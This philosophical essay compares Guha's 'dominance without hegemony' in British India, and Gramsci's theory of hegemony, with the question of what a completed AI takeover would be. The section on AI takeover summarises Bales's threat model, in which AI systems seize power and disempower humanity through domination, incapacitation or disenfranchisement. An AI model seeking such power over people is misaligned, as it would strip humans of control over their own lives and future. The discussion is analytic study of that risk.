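# Does a takeover need the consent of the governed? Dominance without hegemony, from British India to AI

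## The question and the case of British India

"Dominance without hegemony" is the historian Ranajit Guha's description of British rule in India. Dominance is power over a subordinate population, which rulers exercise through some mixture of force and persuasion. Guha calls it hegemony when persuasion outweighs force. In *Dominación sin hegemonía*, the Spanish edition of his *Dominance without Hegemony* (1997), he argues that persuasion outweighed force in the British state at home but not in the state the British built in India.

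On one view of conquest, an army can seize a country, but the conquest is complete only when the conquered accept their new rulers. This is a completion test, a rule for deciding when a conquest or takeover is finished. Combined with Guha's history, the test gives an odd result. The East India Company acquired the revenue administration of Bengal in 1765, and Britain left India in 1947. For those 182 years British officials taxed Indians, tried them in court and recruited them as soldiers, yet by this test the conquest was no closer to complete in 1947 than in 1765.

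Guha's claim is about the kind of state the British ran, and it implies an unfinished conquest only when combined with the completion test. One way out of the puzzle is to reject the test, since a conquest that can last that long without acceptance may not need acceptance to be complete. Another is to reject the history and hold that enough Indians did accept British rule. Guha thought that historians of the empire had long assumed this, writing about British rule as if it rested on the population's consent. A third possibility is that the test and the history may both be sound, in which case a conquest can remain incomplete and still give the conquerors nearly everything they came for.

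### A short chronology

The East India Company, a London corporation with a royal charter and its own army, had traded in Indian ports since the seventeenth century. In June 1757, at Plassey in Bengal, its troops defeated the Nawab, the ruler of the province, with the help of a conspiracy among his commanders. The Company then replaced him with a man of its choosing. Eight years later the Mughal emperor, still in name the sovereign of much of India, granted the Company the Diwani, the right to collect the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa.

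Guha begins his first chapter with this grant. He writes that the one Indian battle Britain never won started in 1765, by which he means the battle over India's past. As holder of the Diwani, the Company had to know who owned the land before it could tax it, and ownership in Bengal was hard to understand without knowing its history. The Company's officials therefore wrote the history they needed to collect taxes, and Indians later wrote their own histories to challenge it.

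Over the following decades the Company fought its way across the subcontinent. It defeated Mysore in the south in 1799, broke the Maratha states of western and central India in 1818 and annexed the Sikh kingdom of the Punjab in 1849. Several hundred Indian princes kept their thrones under British supervision. On 10 May 1857, Indian soldiers of the Company's army mutinied at Meerut, near Delhi, and killed several of their officers. The mutiny grew into a rebellion across much of northern India, which the British took more than a year to put down. Parliament ended the Company's rule in 1858 and gave the government of India to the Crown. Strictly, "Raj" refers only to Crown rule, but Guha uses it for the Company's rule too, and this wider sense is more convenient.

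The empire in India reached its full extent in 1885 with the conquest of Upper Burma, which Copland (2001), in *India 1885-1947*, calls the last major conquest of the Raj. That December, a meeting in Bombay founded the Indian National Congress, the party that eventually took over from the British. In 1919 troops fired on an unarmed crowd at Amritsar. Mohandas Gandhi led mass campaigns of non-cooperation from 1920 and civil disobedience from 1930, and in 1942 the government arrested the whole Congress leadership after it called on the British to "quit India". India and Pakistan became independent in August 1947, and perhaps 13 million people crossed the new frontier in search of safety.

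### Gramsci, Guha and the Subaltern Studies group

Guha took the word "hegemony" from Antonio Gramsci (1891–1937), a Sardinian journalist and revolutionary who led the Communist Party of Italy. Gramsci used it to mean leadership to which other groups consent, which is close to Guha's sense but not identical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Antonio Gramsci*, Mussolini's government arrested him in November 1926, and a special tribunal sentenced him to more than twenty years in prison. Between 1929 and 1935 he filled thirty-three notebooks with reflections on why revolution had succeeded in Russia and not in the countries to its west. Part of his answer was that western ruling classes had won a degree of consent from the people beneath them. He wrote under a prison censor and not for publication, and readers have argued over his meaning ever since.

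Ranajit Guha (1923–2023) came from a landholding family in eastern Bengal, now Bangladesh, and grew up under the British rule he later wrote about. He joined the Communist Party of India as a young man and moved away from politics after the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956. He moved to Britain in 1959 and taught at the University of Sussex, then ended his career at the Australian National University. His first book was about the Permanent Settlement of 1793, in which the Company fixed Bengal's land tax and turned the tax collectors into landlords. His second, published in 1983, was a study of peasant revolts. The essay that set out the argument of *Dominance without Hegemony* first appeared in 1989.

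By then Guha had spent several years editing *Subaltern Studies*, a series he launched with eight younger scholars in 1982. "Subaltern" is Gramsci's word for people outside the elite, such as peasants and labourers. *Subaltern Studies and Postcolonial Historiography* (Chakrabarty 2000) describes two schools that the group was writing against. The first was a group of historians at Cambridge, whose best-known member, Anil Seal, traced Indian nationalism to a small English-educated elite that "competed and collaborated" with the British for power and privilege. The second was a nationalist school, which credited the freedom struggle to leaders like Gandhi and Nehru, who had united the Indian people behind them. Guha thought both schools elitist. He argued that peasants and workers had their own politics, with its own ways of mobilising people, and that it did not depend on the elite for its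 existence. If he is right, a Calcutta barrister's dealings with the government, however friendly, are not evidence of a Bengali villager's attitude towards it.

### Consent, collaboration and acquiescence

In the Indian case, "acceptance" can refer to at least three things that people gave, or might have given, their rulers.

Consent is agreement that the rulers are entitled to rule, or that their rule is in one's own interest. The early Congress comes close to an example. Its leaders wanted more Indians in the government of India, and Zachariah, in *Responses to Empire* (2006), describes their movement as neither particularly radical nor anti-British. One of them, the businessman Dadabhai Naoroji, claimed a place in the British Parliament as a British subject and won a seat there as a Liberal in 1892. He also severely criticised what the Raj was doing to India's economy, in a book he called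 *Poverty and Un-British Rule in India*. The title makes most sense as the complaint of a man who would have accepted properly British rule. His consent, then, depended on Britain governing India by the principles it professed at home. Consent of this kind rests on reasons, and people can withdraw it when the reasons fail. After the Amritsar massacre, according to Zachariah, Indians could no longer sustain their faith that Britain's professed principles would win.

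Collaboration means working for the rulers or carrying out their orders, for whatever reason. The word has had connotations of treason since the Second World War, but historians of empire often use it without them. Copland reports that by 1887 over 20,000 people drew government salaries of more than 75 rupees a month, and several hundred thousand others held humbler jobs in the post, the army, the police and public works. Europeans in the public service numbered just over 6,000, so Indians did most of this work. A postman in Madras helped keep the mail running whether he admired Queen Victoria or just needed the wages.

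Acquiescence means not resisting, for whatever reason. Copland finds that the great majority of Indians in the late nineteenth century paid their taxes, obeyed the law and took the Raj as a given. People can take a government as a given without approving of it.

People can collaborate or acquiesce from any motive, so neither is by definition the same as consent. Collaboration also occurred without consent in practice. In the Himalayan district of Kumaun, British officials made villagers carry baggage for touring civil servants and the army, put up rest huts, and haul iron and timber for bridges. The government was supposed to pay for this labour, but according to Guha, the villagers received nothing. They collaborated by carrying out the orders, but it would be absurd to infer from this that they thought the British were entitled to give them.

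Acquiescence without consent is harder to demonstrate, because people who keep quiet leave few records of what they think. The Subaltern Studies historians therefore looked for evidence in rebellions. Chatterjee (2022), in *Struggles for Hegemony have not Ceased*, recalls their view that the subaltern classes seemed subservient in ordinary times but revealed a mind of their own when they rebelled. Guha's 1983 book examined more than a hundred peasant revolts between 1783 and 1900. In almost every one, as Chakrabarty summarises it, the rebels began by attacking the signs of rank, either destroying them or adopting their superiors' dress and manner of speech. Since the rebels knew from the start which symbols to attack, they had probably resented them for some time.

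This conclusion is only probable, however. A revolt is good evidence that the rebels did not consent when they rose, but they may have consented earlier, and the revolt does not show whether villages that did not join it consented. The Indian record establishes that people can work for their rulers, or leave them unchallenged, without agreeing to be ruled. It is much harder to know how many Indians were in that position in any given year.

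Even so, two people can agree on every fact about the Raj and still disagree about whether the conquest was complete, because they have different kinds of acceptance in mind. If collaboration and acquiescence are enough, then on Copland's description the British had completed their conquest by the 1880s. But if a conquest needs consent, Naoroji and his colleagues are weak evidence that a population of some 250 million had given it.

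### AI takeover

The same ambiguity arises in discussions of whether artificial intelligence might one day take power from humanity. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, defines an AI takeover as AI systems actively seizing power and thereby disempowering humanity. He distinguishes this from cases in which some humans use AI to seize power over the rest, or in which AI makes the world too complex for people to steer. He defines power roughly as anything, such as money or a widely useful technology, that helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of goal.

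Bales's main point is that the first half of the definition does not by itself entail the second. When AI systems gain illegitimate power over others, humans must lose power, because someone has to be subject to it. But AI systems could gain power in the sense of a capacity to get things done without humans losing any. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer grows rich and more capable, and the patients become more capable too. The usual argument that AI systems would seek power is about capacity, since it rests on the claim that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. To show that humans would be disempowered, one must also show, for instance, that the systems would take resources people need or use their capacity to control people. Bales considers such steps possible. He adds that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and he regards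 the case for expecting AI of that kind as speculative.

Disempowerment can take three forms in his account. In domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. This is narrower than Guha's dominance, which need not be illegitimate. In incapacitation, people lose the ability to build a decent life, with food, shelter and the company of others. In disenfranchisement, humanity as a species loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

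Human attitudes matter in this scheme mainly because of the word "illegitimate". Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how the players train and who plays where, with the team's consent and for the team's good. The coach has power over the players but does not disempower them. Consent might therefore affect whether an AI system's power over people counts as domination. But humanity could be disenfranchised, losing its say over the future, whether or not anyone had agreed to it.

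Would a takeover by AI systems be complete only once people had consented, collaborated, or at least acquiesced? Or could it rest on dominance alone, as Guha believed British rule in India did?

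## Gramsci's test: do the rulers lead, or only dominate?

Gramsci worked out a way to tell whether a ruling class leads a society or only dominates it. He never laid down a rule for when a conquest is complete, but his test can serve as one if we add the premise that conquerors who only dominate a country have not finished conquering it.

### Leading allies and dominating enemies

The central passage is on page 57 of the standard English edition, *Selections from the Prison Notebooks of Antonio Gramsci* (1971). Gramsci writes that a social group is supreme in two ways. It dominates opposing groups, which it tries to destroy or subdue, by armed force if necessary, and it gives "intellectual and moral leadership" to related or allied groups. Domination here means rule by force, so it is narrower than Guha's dominance, which includes persuasion. Gramsci usually uses "hegemony" to mean leadership.

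Gramsci adds that a group can and must lead before it wins governmental power, and must keep leading afterward. In an earlier draft of the same note, he warns against relying only on the material force that comes with office.

The same rulers can therefore lead one part of a population and dominate another, so whether they lead depends on which group is meant. Timing also matters, because a party that takes office with a large following already has some of the leadership it needs, while an invader usually has to build it from nothing.

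Gramsci defines the state as political society plus civil society, or hegemony protected by the armour of coercion (p. 263). Political society is roughly the government, including its army, police and courts. Civil society is made up of organisations usually called private, and in a letter from prison he lists the church, the trade unions and the schools. By this definition, a government that controls only the ministries and the barracks controls only part of the state.

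On pages 275 and 276, Gramsci describes what happens when leadership fails. A ruling class that has lost consent no longer leads but only dominates, by coercive force alone. The sign of this is that the mass of people no longer believe what they used to. Gramsci was thinking of Europe after the First World War, where established ruling classes had lost consent. Foreign conquerors may never have had any to lose, so his passages on war and on the unification of Italy are more useful for their case.

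### When a war of conquest ends

Gramsci writes on page 229 that an ordinary war ends when one side has destroyed the other's army and occupied its territory, or when nobody doubts that it could. He thought political struggle was far more complicated, and compared it to colonial wars and the old wars of conquest, in which the victors mean to stay. They disarm and disperse the defeated army, but the struggle continues in politics and in preparations for more fighting. His main example is India, where he counts strikes, Gandhi's boycotts and the secret gathering of weapons as three forms of an unfinished war with the British.

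Here Gramsci comes closest to saying when a conquest ends, though he mostly says that it does not end when the army surrenders. The most obvious positive condition to draw from the passage is that a conquest ends when the conquered stop struggling, but that requires only acquiescence. People who had given up hope would meet this condition as well as people who had come to agree with their rulers.

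The idea of leadership connects this to consent. In *The Antinomies of Antonio Gramsci*, Anderson (2017) approvingly quotes the historian Eric Hobsbawm, who wrote that the basic problem of hegemony is how revolutionaries come to be accepted not just as "unavoidable rulers" but "as guides and leaders". Anyone applying the completion test has to decide which of these a conqueror needs to be, and page 229 does not settle it.

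Gramsci took his best-known terms, war of manoeuvre and war of position, from the same military comparison. A war of manoeuvre relies on rapid attack and breakthrough. A war of position is trench warfare, in which the result depends on the industry, supplies and organisation behind the lines. On the western front, an artillery barrage sometimes seemed to have destroyed the enemy's whole defensive system but had destroyed only the outer surface, and the advancing troops then ran into a line that still held. Gramsci thought the same happened in politics. In Russia in 1917 the state was everything and civil society was weak, so the Bolsheviks could take power in a single assault. In western Europe, he writes on page 238, the state was only an outer ditch, with a system of fortresses behind it. Revolutionaries there would have to fight a war of position, winning over the institutions of civil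 society one after another.

If Gramsci is right, acceptance matters more in some societies than in others. In a society where people have few organisations of their own, whoever seizes the government gains most of the power there is, and can seek consent later or not at all. But if churches, unions and newspapers are strong, the new rulers may control every ministry and still find that the country does not follow them.

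### The unification of Italy

Gramsci's main example of a state built without popular consent is his own country, Italy. The Risorgimento was the movement that united the Italian states into a single kingdom between 1859 and 1870. The kingdom of Piedmont, in the north-west, was mainly responsible for unification, through its army, its diplomacy and its prime minister, Cavour. Two parties competed to lead the movement. Cavour's party, the Moderates, consisted of company bosses, estate managers, rich farmers and industrialists. The Action Party was republican, and its most famous figures were Mazzini and Garibaldi.

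Gramsci explains the Moderates' victory by their leadership. They attracted educated men across the peninsula without needing much of a programme, partly because they already belonged to the class they spoke for. King Victor Emmanuel II is supposed to have said that he had the Action Party in his pocket, and Gramsci thought this was accurate. The Action Party could have resisted only by taking up the peasants' demands, above all for land. It hesitated because it feared a terror like the one in France in 1793.

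After unification the Moderates and their successors kept absorbing their opponents, a practice Italians called *trasformismo*. From 1860 to 1900 individual opposition politicians joined the governing class, and after that whole groups did. Gramsci comments on page 59 that absorbing an enemy's elite means decapitating the enemy, often for a very long time. In this case, leading a few men was a way to dominate everyone who had looked to them. An observer who counted only the opposition leaders who had joined the government would have thought that consent was growing.

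Gramsci called the whole process a "passive revolution". He took the phrase from Vincenzo Cuoco, a Neapolitan conservative, who had used it to describe the short-lived Naples republic of 1799. An enlightened minority set up that republic on French models and with French troops, while most of the population took no part. Gramsci extended the phrase to any change of regime that gives a country a modern state without mobilising its people. He says that the Piedmontese state did what a leading class should have done, and calls the result "dictatorship without hegemony" (pp. 105–106), which is very close to the title Guha later chose. In *Gramsci's Revolutions*, Thomas (2018) warns against turning passive revolution into a general theory of how states form, and prefers to treat it as a "heuristic formula", an aid to investigation.

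Gramsci contrasts this with the Jacobins, the radical party that governed France in 1793 and 1794. They too forced the pace, but they gave the peasants enough on the land question to win most of rural France over to Paris. Without that policy, he writes, Paris would have had at its doors the Vendée, the western region where peasants fought a guerrilla war against the republic. The policy allowed the Jacobins to give the new French state "a permanent basis".

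Italy's rulers had no such basis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gramsci and Palmiro Togliatti argued in a 1926 party document that the Italian state rested on a compromise between northern industrialists and southern landowners, and that fascism preserved both classes' rule by armed force.

However, the comparison is limited evidence that rulers need consent. The Jacobins fell in 1794, after they had refused the workers of Paris the right to organise and capped their wages, and Gramsci concedes that only a military dictatorship could contain the forces they had released. Italy, meanwhile, stayed united. The comparison supports only the more limited claim that a state whose rulers lead only a narrow elite will have trouble when the rest of the population starts to make demands.

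### What an observer would look for

An observer can put together a checklist from Gramsci's examples, though he left none himself. Peter Thomas, who defends Gramsci in *The Gramscian Moment* (2009), uses "hegemonic apparatus" for the institutions through which a class and its allies fight for power. In the definition that Workers' Liberty (2019) quotes, they run "from newspapers to educational organisations to political parties". The table below lists what an observer might look for in each kind of institution.

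| Where to look | Sign that the rulers lead | Sign that they only dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Schools | Schools outside state control teach that the rulers are entitled to rule | Only schools under a state syllabus teach it, and families teach their children something else |
| Press | Independent papers attack particular policies but take the regime for granted | Support comes from papers that the government owns, pays or censors |
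| Churches | Clergy whom the state neither appoints nor pays defend the regime | Clergy keep silent, or only those on the state's payroll speak up for it |
| Unions, parties and clubs | Leaders who join the government keep their followers | Leaders who join the government lose their followers |
| The ruling group itself | People from the groups below regularly enter it | It stays closed, or admits a few individuals and nobody else |

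Independence matters in most of these rows because praise from an institution the rulers control is evidence of little except that control. Even an independent editor may be cautious, though, so no single sign is enough.

In a passage that Anderson quotes, Gramsci says that hegemony requires the leading group to take account of the interests of those it leads and to make economic sacrifices for them. An observer can also look for such sacrifices in the tax rolls and land laws. If the rulers have never conceded anything that cost them money, their claim to lead is doubtful.

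A government that leads and one that only dominates may look alike in quiet years, so the best evidence comes from a crisis. Gramsci's image of the ditch and the fortresses implies that when war or economic collapse shakes a government that leads, the institutions of civil society will support it, whereas they will stand aside or join its enemies if it only dominates.

Rulers fail the test when they have to rely on force because the groups they need no longer believe in them. On pages 60 and 61, Gramsci describes how this tends to happen. Once a dominant group stops bringing the rest of society forward, the educated people it had attracted begin to drift away. Constraint then replaces spontaneous support, at first in disguise and later openly, ending in police measures and coups.

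Gramsci writes that in normal parliamentary rule, force and consent balance each other in varying proportions, without force prevailing "too much" over consent. He never says how much is too much, so two observers could agree on the facts about a country's arrests and newspapers and still disagree about whether its rulers had failed the test.

### Anderson's objection and Thomas's reply

The British historian Perry Anderson, for many years editor of *New Left Review*, first published his essay there in 1976. He argues that Gramsci never settled where consent and coercion belong. In some notes, Gramsci assigns consent to civil society and coercion to the state. In others, he finds hegemony in both, redefines it as a mixture of consent and coercion, and calls the legislature, the executive and the courts organs of "political hegemony". Elsewhere he writes that civil society and the state are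 the same thing.

These differences would change what an observer looks at. If consent belongs to civil society alone, an observer would study churches and newspapers and neglect parliament. Anderson thinks parliament is the main source of consent in the West, because people who elect a government believe that they govern themselves. If coercion belongs to civil society as well, an observer would overlook that only the state has a legal right to use force. And if there is no boundary between the state and civil society, a government newspaper and an independent one count as the same kind of thing, and an observer can't tell fascist Italy from a parliamentary democracy. Anderson acknowledges that Gramsci, who was in a fascist prison, never made that mistake.

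Anderson argues that consent comes from both the state and civil society, while coercion comes from the state alone. He compares consent to paper money under the gold standard, and force to the gold. People paid in notes and rarely saw gold, but the notes had value only because banks held gold in reserve, and in a panic everyone wanted the gold. Similarly, consent ordinarily keeps people obedient, and it can do so because everyone knows there is an army. In a revolutionary crisis the rulers fall back on force, which he calls a law of capitalism.

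If he is right, the absence of soldiers from the streets is poor evidence that rulers don't need them. He admits that only comparative historical research could verify the claim. He also notes a limit to the claim. An army is useful only as long as its soldiers obey, just as gold is valuable only as long as people accept it.

Thomas devoted a large part of *The Gramscian Moment* to answering him, and much of the answer depends on when Gramsci wrote each note. Gramsci revised many of them, so an apparent contradiction may be a difference between an early draft and a later one. The 1971 *Selections* group the notes by subject, which makes this hard to see. Valentino Gerratana's 1975 Italian edition prints the notebooks one by one and includes both drafts.

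In *Gramsci's 'Non-contemporaneity'*, Frosini (2014) traces the argument to a study Gianni Francioni published in 1984. According to Frosini, Anderson treats a passage from early 1930 as the conclusion of Gramsci's thinking about hegemony, and passages from October 1930 and June 1932 as the steps that led to it, even though they were written later. Anderson had Gerratana's edition but, Frosini says, ignored the difference between first and second drafts.

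Thomas argues that the notes, read in the right order, develop a single idea, which he calls the integral state. Fluss (2024) reports that Thomas uses an analogy from the philosopher Spinoza, in which civil society and political society are two attributes of one substance. They are distinct, but neither exists without the other. Progress in Political Economy quotes Thomas as saying that Gramsci meant a "dialectical unity" of the two, not their fusion. For example, a school and a police station are different places, but a lesson about respect for the law has more effect in a town where the police enforce it.

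Anderson replied in his 2017 preface that Thomas assumes a great thinker must be consistent, when original thinkers often contradict themselves. He also noted Gramsci's own warning that his notes were hasty and that checking them might show the opposite of what he had written to be true.

Frosini's dates are a serious problem for Anderson's reading of the notebooks, because a man who refines his view over several years has not contradicted himself. But the dates have no bearing on whether coercion is the final support of the state, which is a question about states rather than about Gramsci's writing. The idea of the integral state doesn't make coercion less important either, since on Thomas's reading what happens in civil society complements the state's power to repress. Pass (2019), in *Reexaminando la Conceptualización de la Hegemonía de Antonio Gramsci*, goes further and calls it an error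 to equate hegemony with leadership by consent, because coercion underpins hegemony. Whichever side one takes, the observer's table should record the force that the rulers hold in reserve.

### From class rule to foreign conquest

Gramsci designed these ideas for classes within one country, and some of the conditions they depend on are missing in a conquest. Hobsbawm, as Anderson summarises him, thought that the strongest element in a ruling class's hegemony was usually that people identified the nation with its state. Foreign rulers lack this advantage. Gramsci's French example shows how much it can matter. He says the Jacobins' land policy won over most of the countryside, except in Brittany and other areas where people spoke a different language and had a national grievance against Paris. Foreign rulers who refuse their subjects the vote also lose what Anderson considers the main source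 of consent, people's belief that they govern themselves.

Gramsci seems to have been undecided about whether a war of position could be fought in the colonies. In one note he restricts it to modern states and says that older forms of struggle persist in the colonies. Yet on page 229 he describes Gandhi's boycotts as a war of position.

Gramsci thought that conquerors could sometimes lead the people they had conquered. In a note that his editors print on page 56, he writes that in a hegemonic system people can move from the groups that are led into the group that leads, and he cites the Roman Empire, which granted citizenship to conquered peoples. The unification of Italy was also close to a conquest, since Piedmont took over independent states. So the test can apply to foreign rule. Foreign rulers may find it harder to pass, and those who pass it as Rome did will eventually have admitted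 so many of the conquered that they can no longer be called foreign.

A more awkward question is whether the conquered count as allies or as enemies. Gramsci expected a ruling class to use force on its enemies, so if a conquered people are simply enemies, he would not call a conqueror's rule incomplete for resting on force alone. He faulted the Action Party for failing to ally itself with the peasants, whose support it needed to stand up to the Moderates, and he praised the Jacobins for winning over peasants whose hostility might have ended the revolution. By that reasoning, the importance of a group's consent depends on what the rulers need from the group and how much it could harm them. Guha's later definition avoids the problem because it depends on the balance of persuasion and coercion across the whole relationship between rulers and ruled, without sorting the ruled into friends and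 enemies.

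## Guha's method: weighing persuasion against coercion

Guha defines hegemony at the end of a short general account of power (pp. 45–49 of the Spanish edition). He begins with the many unequal relationships in British India, where officials had power over subjects, landlords over tenants, high castes over low ones, and husbands over wives. He treats them all as instances of one relation, made up of the dominance (D) of one party and the subordination (S) of the other.

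### From inequality to a definition

Guha writes power as D/S, the relation between dominance (D) and subordination (S). Dominance consists of coercion (C) and persuasion (P). Subordination consists of the two responses to these, collaboration (C°) and resistance (R). The slash joins the two sides of the relation and does not mean division.

D and S logically imply each other. Nobody can dominate unless someone is subordinate, just as nobody can be a creditor unless someone owes them money, and this is true wherever there is power. C and P imply each other only under certain conditions, as do C° and R. An observer who knows only that a country has rulers can't infer how much they persuade or how many of their subjects resist. These are historical facts that differ from one society to another and from one event to the next. Chatterjee regards this separation as the strength of the scheme,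 because it combines a general theory of power with room for what rulers and subjects decide to do.

The scheme has no separate category for acquiescence. A villager who pays his taxes and otherwise avoids the government isn't resisting, so he has to count as a collaborator. Guha's use of the word is broad enough to include him, since obedience is his main example of collaboration. But this means that C° includes both the policeman and the people who merely obey him.

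Guha borrows a term from Marx's economics to compare the components of power. Marx divided a capitalist's outlay into constant capital, which buys machines and materials, and variable capital, which pays wages. He called the proportion between them the organic composition of capital. A mill that spends £80 on machinery and cotton for every £20 in wages has a higher organic composition than a workshop that spends £50 on each, and Marx expected the two businesses to grow differently. Guha proposes that power also has an organic composition. Two regimes may both coerce and persuade, and both meet collaboration and resistance, but differ in character because the proportions differ.

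Hegemony, in Chatterjee's English summary, is "that condition of dominance in which persuasion outweighs coercion". If D is dominance, P is persuasion and C is coercion, then hegemony is D with P > C, and dominance without hegemony is D with C > P.

Guha's definition of hegemony does not include subordination (S). Whether a regime is hegemonic depends on the balance between its rulers' persuasion and coercion, and the subjects' behaviour matters only as evidence of that balance. This is odd for a definition that people might want to use as a test of acceptance, and it makes the definition hard to apply.

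### What the definition implies

Guha defined hegemony as a kind of dominance to correct Gramsci, who usually contrasted the two. He thought the contrast had given liberals a pretext for imagining a state that does not coerce anyone, although Gramsci's own work implied the opposite. Tarascio (2025), in *Le forme dell'egemonia nella parabola dei Subaltern Studies*, attributes part of the difference between Guha and Gramsci to the English translation Guha used, whose editors rendered Gramsci's *direzione* as "leadership" and suggested treating it as interchangeable with "hegemony". Tarascio also objects that the Subaltern Studies group placed the subaltern classes outside hegemony altogether, whereas Gramsci had studied how the two develop together. Mookerjea (2024), in *Hegemony without hegemony*, by contrast, defends Guha's thesis that subaltern politics was an autonomous domain.

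Hegemony in Guha's sense always includes some coercion, because hegemony is a form of dominance and there is no dominance without coercion. A doctor whose patients always follow her advice persuades them but does not rule them. Even full hegemony therefore includes police and prisons, so their presence in a country does not show that its rulers lack hegemony.

The opposite extreme, dominance with no persuasion, is at least conceivable under these definitions, because coercion alone is enough to keep someone subordinate. Guha thought that neither extreme ever occurs in history in its pure form. He writes that even fantasies of total force include a fear of dissent, and that even utopias of total consent include police with truncheons.

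Resistance also remains possible however persuasive the rulers are. Even when nobody is resisting, Guha treats resistance as present, as a "zero sign" that accompanies collaboration. If resistance ever eliminated collaboration completely, subordination would end, and so would that round of dominance. He adds that Indian politics never reached this point under the Raj.

Guha's scheme thus has a condition for when a period of rule ends, but none for when a conquest is complete. Rulers can be fully dominant, collecting taxes and running courts, while coercion (C) exceeds persuasion (P) throughout. The formula describes the quality of their rule at a given time. One could call a conquest complete when P first exceeds C, but this would be an awkward addition to Guha. The proportions can change in either direction, and Chatterjee stresses that hegemony remains open to crisis and political action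 even after rulers achieve it. A conquest dated this way might be complete in one decade and incomplete in the next.

### Eight idioms of power

After defining the components, Guha refuses to list the acts of coercion and persuasion in British India and compare the totals. He gives three reasons on pages 49 and 50. Politics has no fixed boundary, so the list would never end. The components also affect one another, so an item's meaning depends on what surrounds it. Finally, events can move an item from one heading to another, as when coercion turns into persuasion or collaboration into resistance.

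Guha looks at the idioms in which people exercised power and responded to it, rather than counting. He finds two in each component, one from British political culture and one from Indian traditions older than British rule.

| Component | British idiom | Indian idiom |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion (C) | Order | Danda (punishment, authority) |
| Persuasion (P) | Improvement | Dharma (moral duty) |
| Collaboration (C°) | Obedience | Bhakti (devotion) |
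| Resistance (R) | Rightful Dissent | Dharmic Protest |

**Coercion.** Officials justified the army, the police and the prisons in the name of order. Guha thinks the reach of this idea distinguished India from Britain, because officials in India invoked it in matters that had little to do with state force in Britain. For example, the army ran operations against plague in Pune, and the law allowed Assam's tea planters to hold labourers to their contracts under threat of arrest. English translators usually render the Sanskrit word danda as "punishment", but it also covers power and authority, and the ancient Laws of Manu identify it with the king. Landlords, caste councils and heads of families could appeal to danda when they punished the people beneath them.

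**Persuasion.** Improvement covers whatever the British did to make their relations with Indians less hostile, from schools and land titles to the ban on burning widows. Lord Cornwallis, the governor-general who introduced the Permanent Settlement, used the word and related terms about nineteen times in two official minutes defending the plan. He openly said that one of its purposes was to give landlords secure, profitable estates so that they would have no reason to want a change of rulers if a foreign army invaded. On the Indian side, dharma means roughly virtue or moral duty, including a superior's duty to protect and support those below him. Gandhi drew on it when he urged landlords to hold their wealth as trustees for their tenants. The industrialist Ghanshyamdas Birla told a conference of merchants in 1929 that capitalists who neglected this kind of duty were preparing the ground for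 communism.

**Collaboration.** The idiom of Obedience came from British philosophers such as Hume and Bentham, who held that subjects should normally obey because government serves their happiness. Victorian moralists later turned it into a cult of duty. Guha's main Indian example of this obedience is Gandhi, who in 1899 offered Britain the help of South Africa's Indians in the Boer War and raised a corps of more than a thousand stretcher-bearers. Bhakti is religious devotion, often modelled on a servant's devotion to a master. Guha argues that people extended it to landlords, husbands and kings, which made their submission look voluntary even though it ultimately rested on force.

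**Resistance.** Rightful Dissent rests on the belief, going back to John Locke and the English Revolution of 1688, that subjects have rights a government must not violate. Its Indian forms included marches, trade unions and strikes for higher wages. Dharmic Protest was based on duty and involved no idea of rights. A ruler had to protect his people, and if he failed, they had to correct the wrong. They might sit at the offender's door until he gave way, stop all business in a town, abandon their villages or rise in revolt. The *Mahabharata*, a Sanskrit epic, even tells subjects to kill a king who promises protection and does not give it, as they would a rabid dog.

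Guha warns against reading the table's two columns as separate. In practice the idioms interacted and produced something new. Coercion in British India, for example, differed from both Order in Britain and Danda in the old Hindu texts.

The idioms also extend the scheme beyond relations between the British and the Indians. When a Bengali landlord's men beat a tenant in the name of Danda, this counts towards C even if no British official knew about it. This suits Guha's aim of describing power in colonial society as a whole. It is less useful for judging whether a particular conquest was complete, which requires separating the conquerors' own coercion from coercion that predated them and would have continued without them. Guha does suggest a link between the two. In his account, British rule often left older forms of power in place and sometimes strengthened them, so a landlord whose property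 the British state guaranteed coerced his tenants partly with its backing.

### Classifying English education

English-language education looks like a clear case of persuasion, and Guha lists it under Improvement. William Bentinck, governor-general from 1828 to 1835, made English the main language of government and promoted Western-style schooling. He worried that the British were isolated, and wrote that in an emergency most Indians with influence and courage would be more likely to regard them with aversion than to help them. Schools were part of his remedy. Guha thinks the schools did much of what Bentinck wanted, since educated Indians absorbed enough of the liberal case for empire to believe that English rule would make the country happier.

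The graduates, however, belong on the other side of the scheme, under S. As early as the eighteenth century, the Company official Philip Francis wanted Indians to learn English to qualify for employment. A young man who left school for a job in the revenue department was collaborating, though his reasons might have had nothing to do with liberal ideas. Guha points out that the higher castes and classes monopolised education, and that government jobs went largely to educated people. For these families, school was also a way to keep their position.

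The same schools taught Locke, and some graduates who had learned that governments must respect rights asked why theirs did not. Guha finds Naoroji's complaint about "un-British" rule in successive generations of Indian liberals down to Gandhi. Henry Dodwell, a British historian sympathetic to the empire, wrote in 1936 that Western education had created Indian nationalism. Guha rejects the idea that education created Indian politics, but he accepts that the schools, which the British set up to persuade Indians, also helped them resist by supplying much of the language of Rightful Dissent.

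One could also argue that English education was coercive, although Guha does not. Once English was the main language of government, an Indian who wanted to deal directly with its higher offices had to learn the language or depend on someone who knew it. The government did not use violence to make anyone attend school, but it had put those who stayed away at a disadvantage. Whether that counts as coercion depends on how broadly one defines the word.

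Education can therefore go under any of the four headings, and the facts about it do not settle which. An observer who classifies it by Bentinck's purpose will call it persuasion, one who looks at the jobs graduates took will call it collaboration, and one who reads their speeches may call it resistance. The choice affects the verdict on hegemony, because hegemony is defined only by C and P. If an observer counts the schools as persuasion and ignores the dissent they produced, British rule will look more hegemonic than it was.

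Other items raise the same difficulty. Guha puts the plague operations in Pune under Order because soldiers carried them out, but an official who wanted to save lives could have put them under Improvement. Payments are even harder to classify. Cornwallis offered landlords a profitable estate in the hope that they would support the government, and Guha counts this as persuasion. During the First World War, officials in the Punjab used bribes as well as beatings to get peasants into the army. Guha counts the whole campaign as coercion, with good reason, because some of the men who refused were shot. But he never states a rule for deciding when a payment is persuasion and when it is part of coercion.

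### How much is "more"?

Classification matters more because Guha has no way to measure the items once he has sorted them. Marx could compare £80 of machinery with £20 of wages because both have a price. A term in prison and a term at school have no common unit, so P > C is written as an inequality between two numbers, but there are no numbers to put into it.

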